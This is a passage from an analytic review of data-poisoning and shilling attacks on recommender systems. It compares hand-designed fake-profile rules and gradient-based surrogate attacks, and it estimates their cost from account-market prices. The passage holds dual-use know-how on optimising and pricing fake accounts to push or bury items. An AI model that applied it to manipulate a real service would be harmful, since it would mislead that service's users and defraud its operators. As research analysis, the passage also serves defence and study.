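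With 100 accounts, the average attack shifted item-based predictions almost seven times as far as the random attack but got the films into fewer lists. Increasing the average attack from 25 to 100 accounts raised the shift but lowered the hit ratio. Lam and Riedl had already noticed that the item-based method seldom predicts very high or very low ratings. A half-star increase may therefore lift a film's predicted rating from poor to middling and still leave it outside the top 40. Mobasher and colleagues add that an attack may also change other items' scores, and with them the score needed to enter the list.

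The two measures also depended on different properties of the film. Under the user-based method, the number of genuine ratings a film had explained 87 percent of the variation in top-40 gains from the strongest push, and films with few ratings gained the most. However, the number of ratings was a poor guide to prediction shift. A film's mean rating correlated with prediction shift but not with top-40 gains.

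Nuking with 100 average-attack accounts cut the target films' top-40 appearances by 75 percent under the user-based method and 71 percent under the item-based one. The random attack backfired on the item-based method, where the films it rated 1 appeared more than four times as often as before. Lam and Riedl were unsure why. Random profiles may merely scramble the target's column, so that the prediction drifts towards Ann's typical rating whichever way the attacker meant to move it. That drift would be upwards for a disliked film, which would fit the small upward shifts they measured for both push and nuke, but it doesn't explain how the films reached the top 40.

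The DePaul group used the smaller MovieLens 100K dataset, which has 943 users, and attacked 50 films one at a time. Their fake profiles rated far fewer films than Lam and Riedl's. Williams used filler ratings for 6 percent of the catalogue in the random attack and 3 percent in the others. Against the user-based method, an attack size of 5 percent, or about 47 profiles, produced a prediction shift of 1.7 with the average attack and just over 1.4 with the random attack. The bandwagon attack, built on the five most-rated films, came close to the average attack without using any film's mean rating.

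A shift of 1.4 is enough to move a film with an average rating to the top of the scale. However, 33 of the 50 target films had 50 or fewer ratings, so for most of them the fake raters roughly equalled or outnumbered the genuine ones. The results are much weaker evidence about attacks on well-known films.

Mobasher and colleagues ran the average and bandwagon attacks against the item-based method on the same data. Predictions shifted by less than 0.6 even when the fake profiles equalled 15 percent of the real users, and the hit ratio stayed below about 3 percent for lists of up to 50 films. Their longer article, *Toward trustworthy recommender systems* (2007), still described both methods as highly vulnerable to specific attacks. The damage to the item-based method came mainly from the segment attack, not from the four rules in the table.

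The findings on nuking are less settled. Williams found that love/hate was the most effective nuke attack against the user-based method, and that the random attack was more effective than the average attack, which he called somewhat surprising. Lam and Riedl had found the average attack more effective. They used a larger dataset and profiles that covered the whole catalogue, but neither study shows which difference was responsible.

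### What the rules could not do

None of these rules involves checking whether the target enters anyone's list, so an attacker who follows one has no way to improve a profile that isn't working. The DePaul group's figures show the rules at their best, because the group chose the filler sizes that had the largest effect in their own tests, which an outsider usually can't do. The group's own accounts also differ on what works. Williams, Bhaumik and colleagues state in *Evaluation of Profile Injection Attacks In Collaborative Recommender Systems* that a random attack usually has to rate every item to be effective, whereas Williams got his best results with a filler size of 6 percent.

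The rules also stay the same whatever the recommender. According to Williams, they work well because their designers reverse-engineered the algorithms, which were mostly neighbour methods. Williams and colleagues tested a recommender that sorts users into 30 overlapping groups and compares Ann with the groups instead of with individual accounts. They reported that it was significantly more robust against every attack they had identified. On services that record only clicks, much of the design no longer applies. Random and average profiles become identical, because a click has no value to centre on a mean, and the love/hate attack is impossible.

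Profiles made by one rule also resemble one another. Their filler items vary, but their ratings follow the same pattern and they all contain the target. Bandwagon profiles share the same bestsellers too. Williams used regularities like these to train a detector. Many strange profiles that all favour the same item are much stronger evidence of an attack than a single strange profile, which may belong to an eccentric user.

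Researchers now use the hand-designed attacks mainly as baselines, and sometimes as starting points. The 2020 paper *Attacking Recommender Systems with Augmented User Profiles* compared its computed profiles with random, average and bandwagon ones. *Empowering shilling attacks with Katz and Exclusivity-based relatedness* extends the bandwagon attack by choosing what goes into the fake profiles based on how items are related. A new attack that beats these baselines has not necessarily beaten them at their best. Giving every method the same profile size may handicap the older ones, since Williams's random and average attacks worked best at different sizes. On click data, the random baseline is just the target plus arbitrary items, so almost any sensible method should beat it.

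## How are fake profiles computed against an unseen system?

An attacker who follows hand-designed rules can't tell whether her profiles are working. She can test them on a recommender she trains herself. She adds fake users to its data, sees how high it ranks the target item for real users, changes the fake users and tries again. This surrogate model stands in for the victim model, which she can't inspect. Once the profiles work on the surrogate, she enters them into accounts on the real service and hopes they transfer, meaning that they also work on the victim model.

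### The two-level problem

The attacker faces the same two-level problem as someone poisoning a classifier. For clicks and other implicit feedback, Tang and colleagues write it as

$$\min_{\hat X}\; L_{\text{adv}}(R_{\theta^*}) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \Big( L_{\text{train}}(X, R_\theta) + L_{\text{train}}(\hat X, \hat R_\theta) \Big)$$

$X$ contains the real users' rows of 0s and 1s, and $\hat X$ contains the fake users' rows. The surrogate has parameters $\theta$ and gives scores $R_\theta$ to real users and $\hat R_\theta$ to fake users. $L_{\text{train}}$ measures how badly those scores fit the recorded clicks, and $\theta^*$ is the surrogate's parameters after training on all the rows. The attack loss $L_{\text{adv}}$ depends only on real users' scores, since the attacker doesn't care what the service recommends to her fake accounts.

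To push a target item $t$, they use

$$L_{\text{adv}} = -\sum_{u} \log \frac{e^{r_{u,t}}}{\sum_i e^{r_{u,i}}}$$

Suppose the catalogue has three items, and Ann's scores are 1 for the target and 2 and 0 for the others. The fraction is 2.7/(2.7 + 7.4 + 1.0) = 0.24, and Ann adds 1.41 to the loss. If the target's score rises to 3, the fraction becomes 0.71 and she adds only 0.35. The attacker can't use the hit ratio itself here because it stays flat until the target enters somebody's list and then jumps, so it has no useful gradient. But the smooth loss gives at least as much weight to users for whom the target is too far down to have a realistic chance of reaching the list as to users for whom it is just below the list. According to *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, a later attack called DADA focuses more on users who are easy to influence.

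The search for good fake rows repeats four steps:

1. Train the surrogate on the real rows and the current fake rows.
2. Compute $L_{\text{adv}}$ from the real users' scores.
3. Compute the gradient of $L_{\text{adv}}$ with respect to every entry in the fake rows, and move each entry a little in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. Turn the entries, which are now fractions, back into 0s and 1s.

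The last step, a projection, turns each entry into a click or a blank. In one experiment, Tang and colleagues turned every entry of at least 0.2 into a click. This threshold doesn't limit how many items a fake user clicks. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* sets a limit by keeping only the $N$ highest entries in each fake user's row, where $N$ is the average number of items that real users clicked. If a row contains 0.9, 0.3, 0.25 and 0.1, the threshold produces three clicks, while a limit of $N = 2$ produces two.

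Tang and colleagues' main experiment had 131 fake users and about 14,000 items, or roughly 1.8 million yes-or-no choices. Even if every fake user had to click exactly 40 items, about the average for real users in that data, the number of possible combinations would have about 15,000 digits. The gradient indicates which way to adjust all 1.8 million entries at once, but it can lead to a solution that no small change would improve, even though a very different set of profiles would do better.

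### The gradient that passes through training

Most of the difficulty is in step 3. A fake click can affect the loss in two ways, and the chain rule separates them:

$$\nabla_{\hat X} L_{\text{adv}} = \frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial \hat X} + \frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial \theta^*} \cdot \frac{\partial \theta^*}{\partial \hat X}$$

The first part is the effect a fake click would have if the trained parameters stayed fixed. The second is its effect through training, where the click changes the parameters, which then change real users' scores. With matrix factorisation trained by gradient descent, Ann's score is $p_u \cdot q_i$. That formula contains no fake clicks, so the first part is zero and the attacker depends entirely on the second.

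Tang and colleagues wrote that four earlier studies had completely ignored the second part, and so had treated the trained model as independent of the fake data. One of the four was by Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, and the criticism is a little unfair to it. Li and colleagues attacked models trained by alternating minimisation, which solves for the user vectors with the item vectors fixed, then does the reverse, and repeats. When this process settles, each item's vector follows from the ratings and vectors of the users who rated it. If every vector is a single number, the formula is

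$$q_i = \frac{\sum_u p_u\, r_{u,i}}{\lambda + \sum_u p_u^2}$$

where the sums include fake users and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the numbers from growing too large. One extra star from a fake user with value $p_f$ therefore raises $q_i$ by $p_f/(\lambda + \sum_u p_u^2)$. Let $\lambda$ and all the users' values be 1. With ten genuine raters and one fake one, the extra star raises $q_i$ by 1/12, or 0.083. With 1,000 genuine raters it raises $q_i$ by 0.001.

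Li and colleagues differentiated the general version of this formula while holding the real users' vectors fixed. Their gradient captures one effect of training, the change in the target's own vector, but misses the later effects, in which the new item vectors change the real users' vectors and those change the item vectors again. Tang and colleagues count the whole calculation as the first part of the gradient because the fake ratings appear explicitly in the formula. They are right that the gradient is incomplete, but "completely ignored" is too strong.

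To measure the worst case, Li and colleagues assumed in 2016 that the attacker knew all the data, the algorithm and its parameters. Their attack chose random items for each fake user to rate and used the gradient to set the ratings. A second version pulled the ratings towards each item's mean, which made the profiles look more ordinary but the attack slightly less damaging. On a MovieLens dataset with 20 million ratings, both versions did more harm than random ratings. To push an item, however, they maximised the sum of its predicted ratings over all users, not the number of recommendation lists it entered.

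To compute the full gradient, the attacker stores the surrogate's parameters after every training step and traces the effect of each fake click back through all of them, a method called unrolling. Memory and computing time grow with the number of steps, so Tang and colleagues also tried unrolling only the last few. They tested this on artificial data with 900 real users, 100 fake users and 300 items, using weighted regularised matrix factorisation (WRMF), a version of matrix factorisation for click data that treats every blank as weak evidence of no interest. Each round of the search trained the surrogate for 100 steps. Unrolling all 100 gave a hit ratio (HR@10) of 0.568 for the target item, and unrolling only the last five gave 0.368, about 65 percent as much. The attack barely changed how well the model recommended other items. These conditions favoured the attacker because one account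 in ten was fake and the surrogate was also the victim. Tang and colleagues warned that the shortcut might keep a different share of the effect on other data or with another surrogate.

Their second surrogate was an item-based autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an item's whole column into a short code and then reconstructs the column. The network's input includes the fake clicks in that column, so the first part of the gradient is no longer zero. Using that part alone takes almost no extra time or memory, but it produced a weaker attack than adding many unrolled steps. Surprisingly, the exact gradient didn't give the best result. Tang and colleagues suspected that a slightly wrong gradient acts like noise and helps the search escape poor solutions, as noise often does in training neural networks.

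### Choosing the users to optimise for

Fang, Gong and Liu (2020), in *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, kept star ratings but aimed at lists instead of predicted ratings. For each real user, their loss roughly counts how many of the items in her current list $\Gamma_u$ still outscore the target:

$$\sum_{u} \sum_{i \in \Gamma_u} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat r_{u,i} - \hat r_{u,t})/b}}$$

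With $b$ set to 0.01, each term is close to 1 if the listed item scores clearly higher than the target, and close to 0 if it scores clearly lower. If the target already outscores three of the ten items in Ann's list, her terms add up to about 7.

Fang and colleagues optimised the fake profiles for only 400 of the real users, those whose ratings had the most effect on predictions for the target item. They found these users with an influence function, which estimates how much a trained model's prediction would change if one data point were missing, without retraining the model. On Yelp data with 11,534 users, fake accounts equal to 0.5 percent of the real ones raised the average HR@10 from 0.15 percent to 22.6 percent. Optimising for 400 random users gave 16.5 percent, and optimising for everyone gave 23.0 percent. Over two datasets and five attack sizes, choosing users by influence always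 beat choosing them at random, but never beat using everyone by more than 1.9 percentage points. Its main benefit therefore seems to be that an attacker can optimise for a few hundred users instead of all of them.

The attack keeps the optimiser's choice of 20 filler items but discards the computed ratings. It draws new ratings from around each item's mean to make the accounts look normal. The finished profiles are therefore average-attack profiles with better-chosen filler items.

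The data probably explains part of the very large gain on Yelp. The average item had 20 ratings, so about 58 fake accounts, each giving the target the top score, would outnumber its genuine raters. The model also learned only from ratings that users had given, so the thousands of people who had never rated the target did not lower its score.

### What the attacker can see

In a white-box setting, the attacker sees the training data, the type of model and its parameters. Li and colleagues assumed this setting throughout, and Fang and colleagues assumed it in their main tests. In a black-box setting, the attacker can't see the model's type, parameters or gradients. Authors disagree about whether the term also means the attacker can't see the data. Tang and colleagues call an attack black-box when the attacker has the data but not the model, while *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* calls the same situation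 grey-box.

| Setting | Real users' data | Model type and parameters | Where the attacker tests her profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Visible | Visible | On a copy of the victim model |
| Grey-box (black-box in some papers) | Wholly or partly visible | Hidden | On a surrogate model |
| Strict black-box | Hidden | Hidden | On the live service, using the lists it shows |

Real cases can fall between these rows. Fang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew that the victim used matrix factorisation but not how long its vectors were, and who saw only some of the ratings. Guessing the wrong length made little difference, while seeing more ratings helped. This was still a fairly easy test, since the surrogate and the victim were the same kind of model. The grey-box setting also assumes that someone has already collected the data, which itself takes resources.

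### Do the profiles transfer?

Tang and colleagues tested transfer on Gowalla check-in data with 13,100 users and 14,000 venues, where 99.71 percent of the user-venue matrix was empty. They added 131 fake users, equal to 1 percent of the real users, and trained each victim model from scratch on the combined data. The attack promoted a set of five venues, and a user counted as a hit if any of the five appeared in their top 50 recommendations. The table shows the share of users who were hits when the attacker used WRMF as the surrogate and unrolled the last 10 percent of its training steps. Popular venues are in the top 5 percent by number of check-ins, and less visited venues are in the bottom half.

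| Victim model | Popular targets, before | Popular targets, after | Less visited targets, before | Less visited targets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF, same type as the surrogate | 10.1% | 14.1% | 0.05% | 1.8% |
| Item-based autoencoder | 10.4% | 12.7% | 0.05% | 1.4% |
| Neural collaborative filtering, a network that combines user and item vectors | 11.8% | 12.5% | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| Mult-VAE, an autoencoder for users' rows | 9.6% | 16.8% | 0.3% | 1.1% |
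| Collaborative metric learning, which scores by distance between vectors | 11.6% | 16.0% | 0.2% | 1.7% |
| Item-based neighbour method | 15.0% | 25.5% | 0.7% | 1.9% |

The attack transferred to every victim, but its gains varied widely. For popular targets, it gained more against three other models than against the type the attacker had used to prepare it. The largest gain, 10.6 percentage points, was against the item-based neighbour method, which doesn't use learned vectors. The attack gained only 0.8 points against neural collaborative filtering. Similarity between the surrogate and the victim is therefore a poor predictor of success, at least for this surrogate.

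With other surrogates, similarity to the target system seemed to matter more. An item-based autoencoder produced especially effective attacks against Mult-VAE, perhaps because both are autoencoders. Most attacks were much less effective against the neighbour method. A random baseline worked only sometimes.

Profiles computed with the incomplete gradient of earlier work did much worse in most cases than those computed with WRMF and unrolling. But the two attacks also trained the surrogate differently, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gradient. The comparison between autoencoder surrogates does isolate it, and in most cases there, unrolling more steps didn't improve transfer. A more accurate gradient clearly helps an attacker exploit her own surrogate, but the evidence that it helps against a different model is weaker than Tang and colleagues suggest in their main argument.

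One of the two limitations Tang and colleagues named is that items with few clicks were harder to promote, which they attributed to such items lying far from real users in the model's vector space. Less visited venues did have lower final hit ratios and smaller gains in percentage points. Their relative gains were much larger, however, with their hit ratio under WRMF rising more than thirtyfold, compared with about 40 percent for popular venues. Tang and colleagues also removed every venue with fewer than 15 check-ins, so the experiment leaves out new items.

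The result still seems odd given Lam and Riedl's finding that films with few ratings gained the most top-40 places. How the two methods treat missing entries may explain part of the difference. Under Lam and Riedl's neighbour method, fake accounts competed with few real raters when a film had few ratings, while WRMF counts every user who has never clicked an item as slight evidence against it.

The other limitation is that the fake users may be detectable. They clicked a normal mix of popular and obscure venues and didn't cluster in WRMF's vector space, but they appeared to cluster in Mult-VAE's. An operator who identified a few of them could look for the rest nearby.

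### Learning from the live system

An attacker without the data can't train a useful surrogate, but she can experiment on the service itself. PoisonRec (Song and colleagues, 2020) does this with reinforcement learning. *Towards Robust Recommendation* (2024), a review, explains that PoisonRec treats the attack as a Markov decision process, a series of choices in which each one depends on the current state. The program injects fabricated data, receives a reward signal, and adjusts its strategy. This works for any type of recommender. The review also notes that reinforcement learning needs a lot of data and learns unstably. Both weaknesses matter more on a real service than in a simulation, because each trial leaves fake activity behind and the attacker may have to wait for the model to retrain before she learns anything. *Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation* (2020),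 which attacks systems that predict a user's next click, avoids much of this by practising on a simulated recommender and estimating the influence of fake data instead of retraining. However, the simulation may not resemble the victim.

An attacker can also copy the profiles of real users. CopyAttack, from *Attacking Black-box Recommendations via Copying Cross-domain User Profiles* (2020), takes profiles from a different site, on the reasoning that operators can easily detect invented ones. A reinforcement learning program selects users to copy, edits their profiles, and injects them into the service under attack. Its reward depends on whether the target item appears in the top-K lists of pretend users that the attacker keeps on that service. The method outperformed its competitors on two real datasets. However, the target item must also exist on the other site. The author of the children's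 fantasy book could copy readers from another bookshop only if that shop already sold her book, so she couldn't use the attack for a launch on a single platform.

### Preparing for the worst nearby model

*Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, published in April 2026, returns to surrogates and argues that attackers fit their profiles too closely to one of them. The authors keep the surrogate but judge each set of profiles by how well it works on the least favourable model close by. This adds a level to the problem:

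$$\min_{\hat X}\; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon}\; L_{\text{adv}}(R_{\theta^* + \delta}) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \Big( L_{\text{train}}(X, R_\theta) + L_{\text{train}}(\hat X, \hat R_\theta) \Big)$$

The attacker first trains the surrogate model to obtain $\theta^*$. She then finds the change $\delta$ to these parameters, with norm at most $\varepsilon$, that increases the attack loss most, and improves her fake profiles against the altered model. Suppose one set of profiles has a loss of 1.0 on the trained surrogate but 3.0 on the worst model nearby, while another has losses of 1.3 and 1.6. An ordinary attack would use the first set, but this method favours the second because its worst-case loss is lower.

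The method approximates $\delta$ with a single gradient step, much as He and colleagues did when they perturbed a recommender's vectors, but the attacker changes only her own surrogate. The step adds little computing time, lengthening Tang and colleagues' attack on MovieLens-1M from 465 to 483 seconds.

The paper also offers a proof. If the victim's parameters $\theta_v$ lie within $\varepsilon$ of the surrogate's, then

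$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_v) \le L_{\text{adv}}(\theta^*) + \varepsilon\, \|\nabla L_{\text{adv}}(\theta^*)\| + \frac{C \varepsilon^2}{2}$$

where the gradient is taken over the parameters and $C$ limits how quickly it can change. The worst-case loss is roughly the sum of the first two terms on the right, so lowering it lowers the limit on the victim's loss. The doubtful part is the assumption that the victim is so close. If someone reversed the order of the entries in every user's and item's vector, matrix factorisation would give exactly the same scores, yet its parameters would have moved a long way. Even two training runs of the same model can therefore end up much further apart than $\varepsilon$, which the authors set to 0.05. An item-based neighbour method has no such vectors to compare. The case for the method has to rest on its experiments.

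The main test used only the five-star ratings from MovieLens-1M, treated as clicks. The attack added 1 percent fake users to the 6,014 real ones, with WRMF as the surrogate. The table shows how many users had at least one of five target films in their top 20. BPR is matrix factorisation trained to rank clicked items above unclicked ones. LightGCN combines the vectors of users and items linked by clicks, and SGL and SimGCL add further training tasks to it.

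| Victim model | No attack | Tang and colleagues' attack | With the worst-case step added | Relative gain from the added step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF | 6.14% | 7.43% | 7.83% | 5% |
| BPR | 2.94% | 3.33% | 4.34% | 30% |
| LightGCN | 4.17% | 4.91% | 6.42% | 31% |
| SGL | 1.71% | 1.96% | 2.29% | 17% |
| SimGCL | 1.52% | 2.03% | 2.34% | 15% |

The added step helped least when the victim model was the same type as the surrogate, as one would expect if the step reduces overfitting to the surrogate. It also improved four other recent attacks against all five victims. The paper claims larger gains of 48 percent on BPR and 27 percent on WRMF from adding the step to Tang and colleagues' attack, but its figures support these only in comparison with no attack.

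The evidence for overfitting is less consistent than the paper implies. Tang and colleagues' attack on its own produced a larger relative increase in hit ratio on SimGCL, an unfamiliar model (34 percent), than on WRMF, the surrogate's own type (21 percent). The SimGCL figures also need some caution, because its hit ratio without any attack is 1.52 percent in this test but 2.42 percent when the paper repeats the test with LightGCN as the surrogate. The attacker's choice of surrogate can't affect an unattacked system, so the two figures should match.

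That second test shows that a more advanced surrogate is not always a better one. With LightGCN as the surrogate instead of WRMF, Tang and colleagues' attack reached 5.32 percent of LightGCN's users, up from 4.91, but only 7.03 percent of WRMF's, down from 7.43. An attacker who can't identify the victim has no sure way to choose between the two surrogates. She also has no sure way to choose $\varepsilon$. A very small value makes the method behave like the attack it builds on, and a large one weakens the method. The paper on this method compares values by their results on the victim model, which a grey-box attacker can't do before she injects her profiles. It also tests only victims that learn vectors for users and items, so it leaves out the neighbour method that was so vulnerable in Tang and colleagues' experiment.

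On a larger service the effect could be very small. The largest dataset tested has 52,643 Amazon users and 91,599 books, so fake accounts equal to 1 percent of users number 526. The strongest combination added the worst-case step to DDSP, an attack that promotes the target alongside items users already like. It raised the hit ratio on LightGCN from 0.158 to 0.207 percent. Across the five victim models, the hit ratios imply that the five target books together reached between 21 and 48 more people, fewer than one for every ten fake accounts.

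## What does an attack cost, and how small can it be?

Whether 526 fake accounts are worth a few dozen extra readers depends on what an account costs, which papers on attacks rarely report. Mobasher and colleagues do separate knowledge cost, the effort of learning about the system and its users, from execution cost, the effort of entering the fake profiles.

Knowledge cost is highest for an attacker who copies whole profiles of real users, because she needs the ratings table. Mobasher and colleagues considered this the least practical approach. They also pointed out that execution cost matters even when software fills in the ratings, because a site can limit how fast anyone builds a profile. Under such a limit, a few short profiles take much less time than many long ones.

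### What accounts and reviews sell for

Most online platforms ask new users to enter a code sent to their phone. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025) tracks what vendors charge to get past this check on more than 500 platforms. In the year to July 2025, the global average price was $0.12 for an Amazon account, $0.10 for X and $0.08 for Shopify, according to the University of Cambridge's summary, *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. Prices varied more by country, from $0.10 in the UK and $0.26 in the US to $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers have to show photo ID. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21 percent of the time with one large vendor and over 90 percent with another. The gap was largely because many platforms block virtual phone numbers.

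Phone verification gets the attacker only an empty account. Accounts with a history cost far more. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) examined 38,000 accounts for sale and found median asking prices of $298 for Instagram and $755 for TikTok. *Chameleon Channels* (2025) found listings worth $366.7 million on one marketplace, Fameswap, but only 1,590 transactions with a disclosed amount, which totaled $1.16 million, or about $730 each. Both studies are a poor guide to the cost of shilling, because much of the price is probably for an audience, and a fake user in a recommender needs a believable history but no followers.

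The attacker can also pay people to open accounts. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) studied a marketplace for such work. The median offer for account fraud was $13 per worker, about a hundred times the price of an Amazon phone verification, though that median comes from only eight offers. The median price for simple social media actions was $1.

Reviews cost more where the reviewer has to buy the product. *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (2024) followed private Facebook groups in which Amazon sellers bought reviews in 2020. Once the five-star review was up, most sellers refunded the price, the PayPal fee and the sales tax, and some added a commission. The seller gets part of this back, since the reviewer's purchase is also a sale. A seller who wanted a one-star review of a rival's product would have to pay the rival's full price, and the customers the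 rival lost might go to somebody else. This is another reason to expect more pushing than nuking, at least on services that tie reviews to purchases.

### A cost formula

A simple formula for the total cost is

$$C = K + \frac{n}{s}\left(\frac{a}{v} + m\,t\,w + B\right)$$

$K$ is the knowledge cost, and $n$ is the number of fake accounts that must still exist when the recommender trains. Only a share $s$ of accounts survives that long, so the attacker must open $n/s$. For each account, she pays $a$ per phone verification attempt, which succeeds with probability $v$. She then rates or clicks $m$ items, each taking $t$ hours at an hourly wage $w$, and spends $B$ on purchases, net of any money she gets back. The formula assumes that she pays for failed verifications and that the operator removes accounts only after she has finished all the ratings, clicks and purchases on them.

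In the example of the children's fantasy author, every number is an assumption except the $0.12 price of a verification. She needs 50 working accounts and half of her accounts survive, so she opens 100. Half of her verifications work, which brings the cost of verification to $0.24 per account. Each account rates 20 items at 30 seconds each, which adds $2.00 in labour at $12 an hour. She also spends $200 on learning about the service. A copy of her own book costs her $4 after she receives her share of the sale, and other books cost $10.

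| What the service requires | Purchases per account | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks or ratings without purchase | None | $424 |
| A purchase for the target item only | $4 | $824 |
| A purchase for every rated item | $194 | $19,824 |

Verification costs $24 in all three cases and hardly matters. Filler is cheap on the first service but accounts for nearly the whole cost on the third. Aiolli, Conti and colleagues state in *On the Feasibility of Crawling-based Attacks against Recommender Systems* that extra ratings cost an attacker less than extra accounts, but this is true only where ratings are free or nearly free.

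The survival rate is the hardest number to estimate. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* reports that platforms had acted on only 19.7 percent of the fraudulent accounts it identified. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on strategic communications, still found bought engagement widely available in its sixth annual test of social media. Neither result covers shops or film sites, whose account checks may be stricter or looser.

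Researchers mostly report attack size and profile size rather than money. This makes methods easier to compare, since prices change daily and differ between countries, while anyone can repeat an experiment with 50 profiles of 20 items on the same public data. But these measures leave out the knowledge an attacker needs, the purchases and the accounts lost to removal. Two attacks of equal size can take very different amounts of effort if one needs the whole ratings table and the other a list of bestsellers. Wang and colleagues add a query budget, which matters to an attacker who learns by repeatedly checking what the service recommends.

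### Shares and absolute numbers

Attack size is usually measured as a percentage of real users. Fifty profiles are about 5 percent of MovieLens 100K, but on a service with 100 million users, even 1 percent is a million accounts, which would cost the book's author about $4.5 million under the assumptions above, without any purchases. Aiolli and colleagues call 1 to 15 percent reasonable but add that the figure could easily be far below 1 percent on today's large services. A fixed percentage also makes profiles larger as the catalogue grows. They used filler equal to 5 percent of the catalogue, which is nearly 900 films per account on the Netflix data.

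However, an attacker on a large service may not need the same percentage. In the simplified matrix factorisation formula from Li and colleagues' attack, the number computed for an item depends only on the people who rated it, so one extra star has the same effect on an item with ten raters whether the service has a thousand other users or a hundred million.

Models for click data usually count blanks too, so the total number of users does enter the calculation. Suppose again that every vector is a single number and every user's number is 1. If $c_i$ people clicked item $i$, $N$ is the number of all users, real and fake, and a blank has a small weight $\alpha$ compared with a click, then

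$$q_i = \frac{c_i}{\lambda + c_i + \alpha\,(N - c_i)}$$

If the target has 10 clicks and the last item on the list has 1,000, the attacker needs 990 fake accounts to make them tie. A larger $N$ lowers both scores, but the items still tie when their clicks are equal, so the number of fake accounts stays the same. Those 990 accounts are about 10 percent of a service with 10,000 users and 0.001 percent of one with 100 million.

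This example ignores taste, so everyone would get the same list. In a real model, the target competes with the items that suit each user. But the example suggests that what matters is how the number of fake clicks compares with the target's genuine clicks and the clicks on the items it has to displace. The number of fake clicks needed probably grows with the size of the service, because successful items on larger services tend to have more clicks, but there is no reason for it to stay at a fixed percentage.

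The target's popularity therefore has two opposite effects. Fifty fake clicks give an item with ten clicks six times its original total but barely change a bestseller's total. But the bestseller is already near the top of many lists, while the obscure item may still be far from reaching them. This may help explain Tang and colleagues' mixed results for popular and less visited venues. The easiest target is an item with few clicks whose rivals also have few. If the last book on the list has 60 clicks, 50 fake accounts are enough, which is one reason for an attacker with a small budget to target a niche audience.

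### What an attacker can learn by crawling

How hard it is to get the data for an attack depends on how much of the ratings table an outsider can collect. On many sites, an item's page lists its reviewers and a reviewer's page lists their reviews, so a program called a crawler can collect ratings by following links between these pages. Aiolli and colleagues simulated this on seven public datasets with between 943 and 480,188 users. Because sites often block visitors who request too many pages, the simulated crawler could open only a small share of the pages.

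Picking pages at random uncovered little, but choosing the page with the most known links to open next nearly always achieved over 60 percent coverage on the small datasets. An improved version also used the review counts that sites such as Booking.com show before a visitor opens an item's page.

They then checked whether a user or item had the same nearest neighbours in the crawled data as in the full data. Up to 90 percent of the neighbours matched on a small dataset and up to 65 percent on a mid-size one. When the crawler opened only 0.1 percent of the pages on MovieLens-1M, fewer than 10 percent of a user's neighbours matched.

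Aiolli and colleagues based their attacks on a crawl of 0.5 percent of the pages. From this data they built random, average and bandwagon profiles, as well as copies of real users with the target item added. They attacked a neighbour-based recommender, adding fake profiles equal to 5 percent of the users. On FilmTrust, a film site with 1,507 users, the attacks worked unless the crawler had picked pages at random. On the larger datasets, every attack that used crawled data failed. The target's predicted rating rose by about one point on the three datasets with detailed results, but this was usually not enough to put it in the top ten. Aiolli and colleagues conclude that crawling gives competitors useful information but usually not enough for a successful shilling attack.

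This conclusion is broader than the experiments justify. On BookCrossing, which has 1,891 users and 17,631 books, the attacks failed even with the full data, so missing data can't explain the failure there. The study also tested only one type of recommender and only hand-designed profiles. Optimised profiles might have worked better with the same data.

Still, the failures show that a large attack can't make up for poorly chosen profiles. Five percent of the Netflix users is about 24,000 accounts, while the average film in that data has about 5,650 ratings, so the fake accounts would have outnumbered its genuine raters by about four to one. But under a neighbour method, fake accounts have no effect unless they resemble the users they are meant to influence, and profiles based on a small sample of the data probably didn't.

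### One fake account

Huang and Li (2023), in *Single-User Injection for Invisible Shilling Attack against Recommender Systems*, injected only one fake profile. Their method, SUI-Attack, treats users and items as points in a network linked by clicks or ratings. It first learns to reconstruct ten statistics of real users, such as how many items they rated and how many of those are popular. It then generates statistics that should give the fake user a strong influence on the model, and links that user to up to 50 items that match them. Most of the candidate items were clicked or rated by a real user who also clicked or rated the target item.

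The SUI-Attack experiments covered seven victim models on three small datasets and measured how many users had the target item in their top 50 recommendations. The table shows the attack's best and worst results with one account, and its results against the same models with 50 accounts. VAE is the Mult-VAE model that Tang and colleagues also attacked, and NGCF is a neural network that works on the graph of users and items.

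| Dataset | Users | Interactions per item | Best case, 1 account (50 accounts) | Worst case, 1 account (50 accounts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and home improvement | 1,208 | 3.3 | VAE, 63.6% (93.7%) | Weighted matrix factorisation, 0.7% (6.2%) |
| Last.fm | 1,892 | 14.9 | VAE, 49.4% (68.3%) | Item autoencoder, 8.7% (16.2%) |
| Automotive | 2,928 | 11.2 | Neural collaborative filtering, 37.6% (81.1%) | NGCF, 8.7% (12.3%) |

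In most cases, one account achieved at least half the hit ratio that the best competing attack achieved with 50 accounts. The small size of the datasets partly explains this surprisingly strong result. Huang and Li chose five target items at random from each dataset, and the average item in the tools data has only 3.3 interactions, so one more is a large increase. The same share of users on a service with 100 million would be between 34,000 and 83,000 accounts, although by the argument about clicks above, an attacker might need far fewer for an item with equally obscure rivals. These experiments don't show how many accounts that would take, because it is also much easier to enter the top 50 in a catalogue of a few thousand items than in one of several million.

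Huang and Li give no hit ratios from before the attack, so it is also unclear how much of the reported ratio the attack caused. After a single random profile was added, the target appeared in 30.1 percent of lists under neural collaborative filtering on the tools data, which seems too high to be the effect of one account with arbitrary items. The targets may already have been in many lists, or the results may vary widely because there were only five of them.

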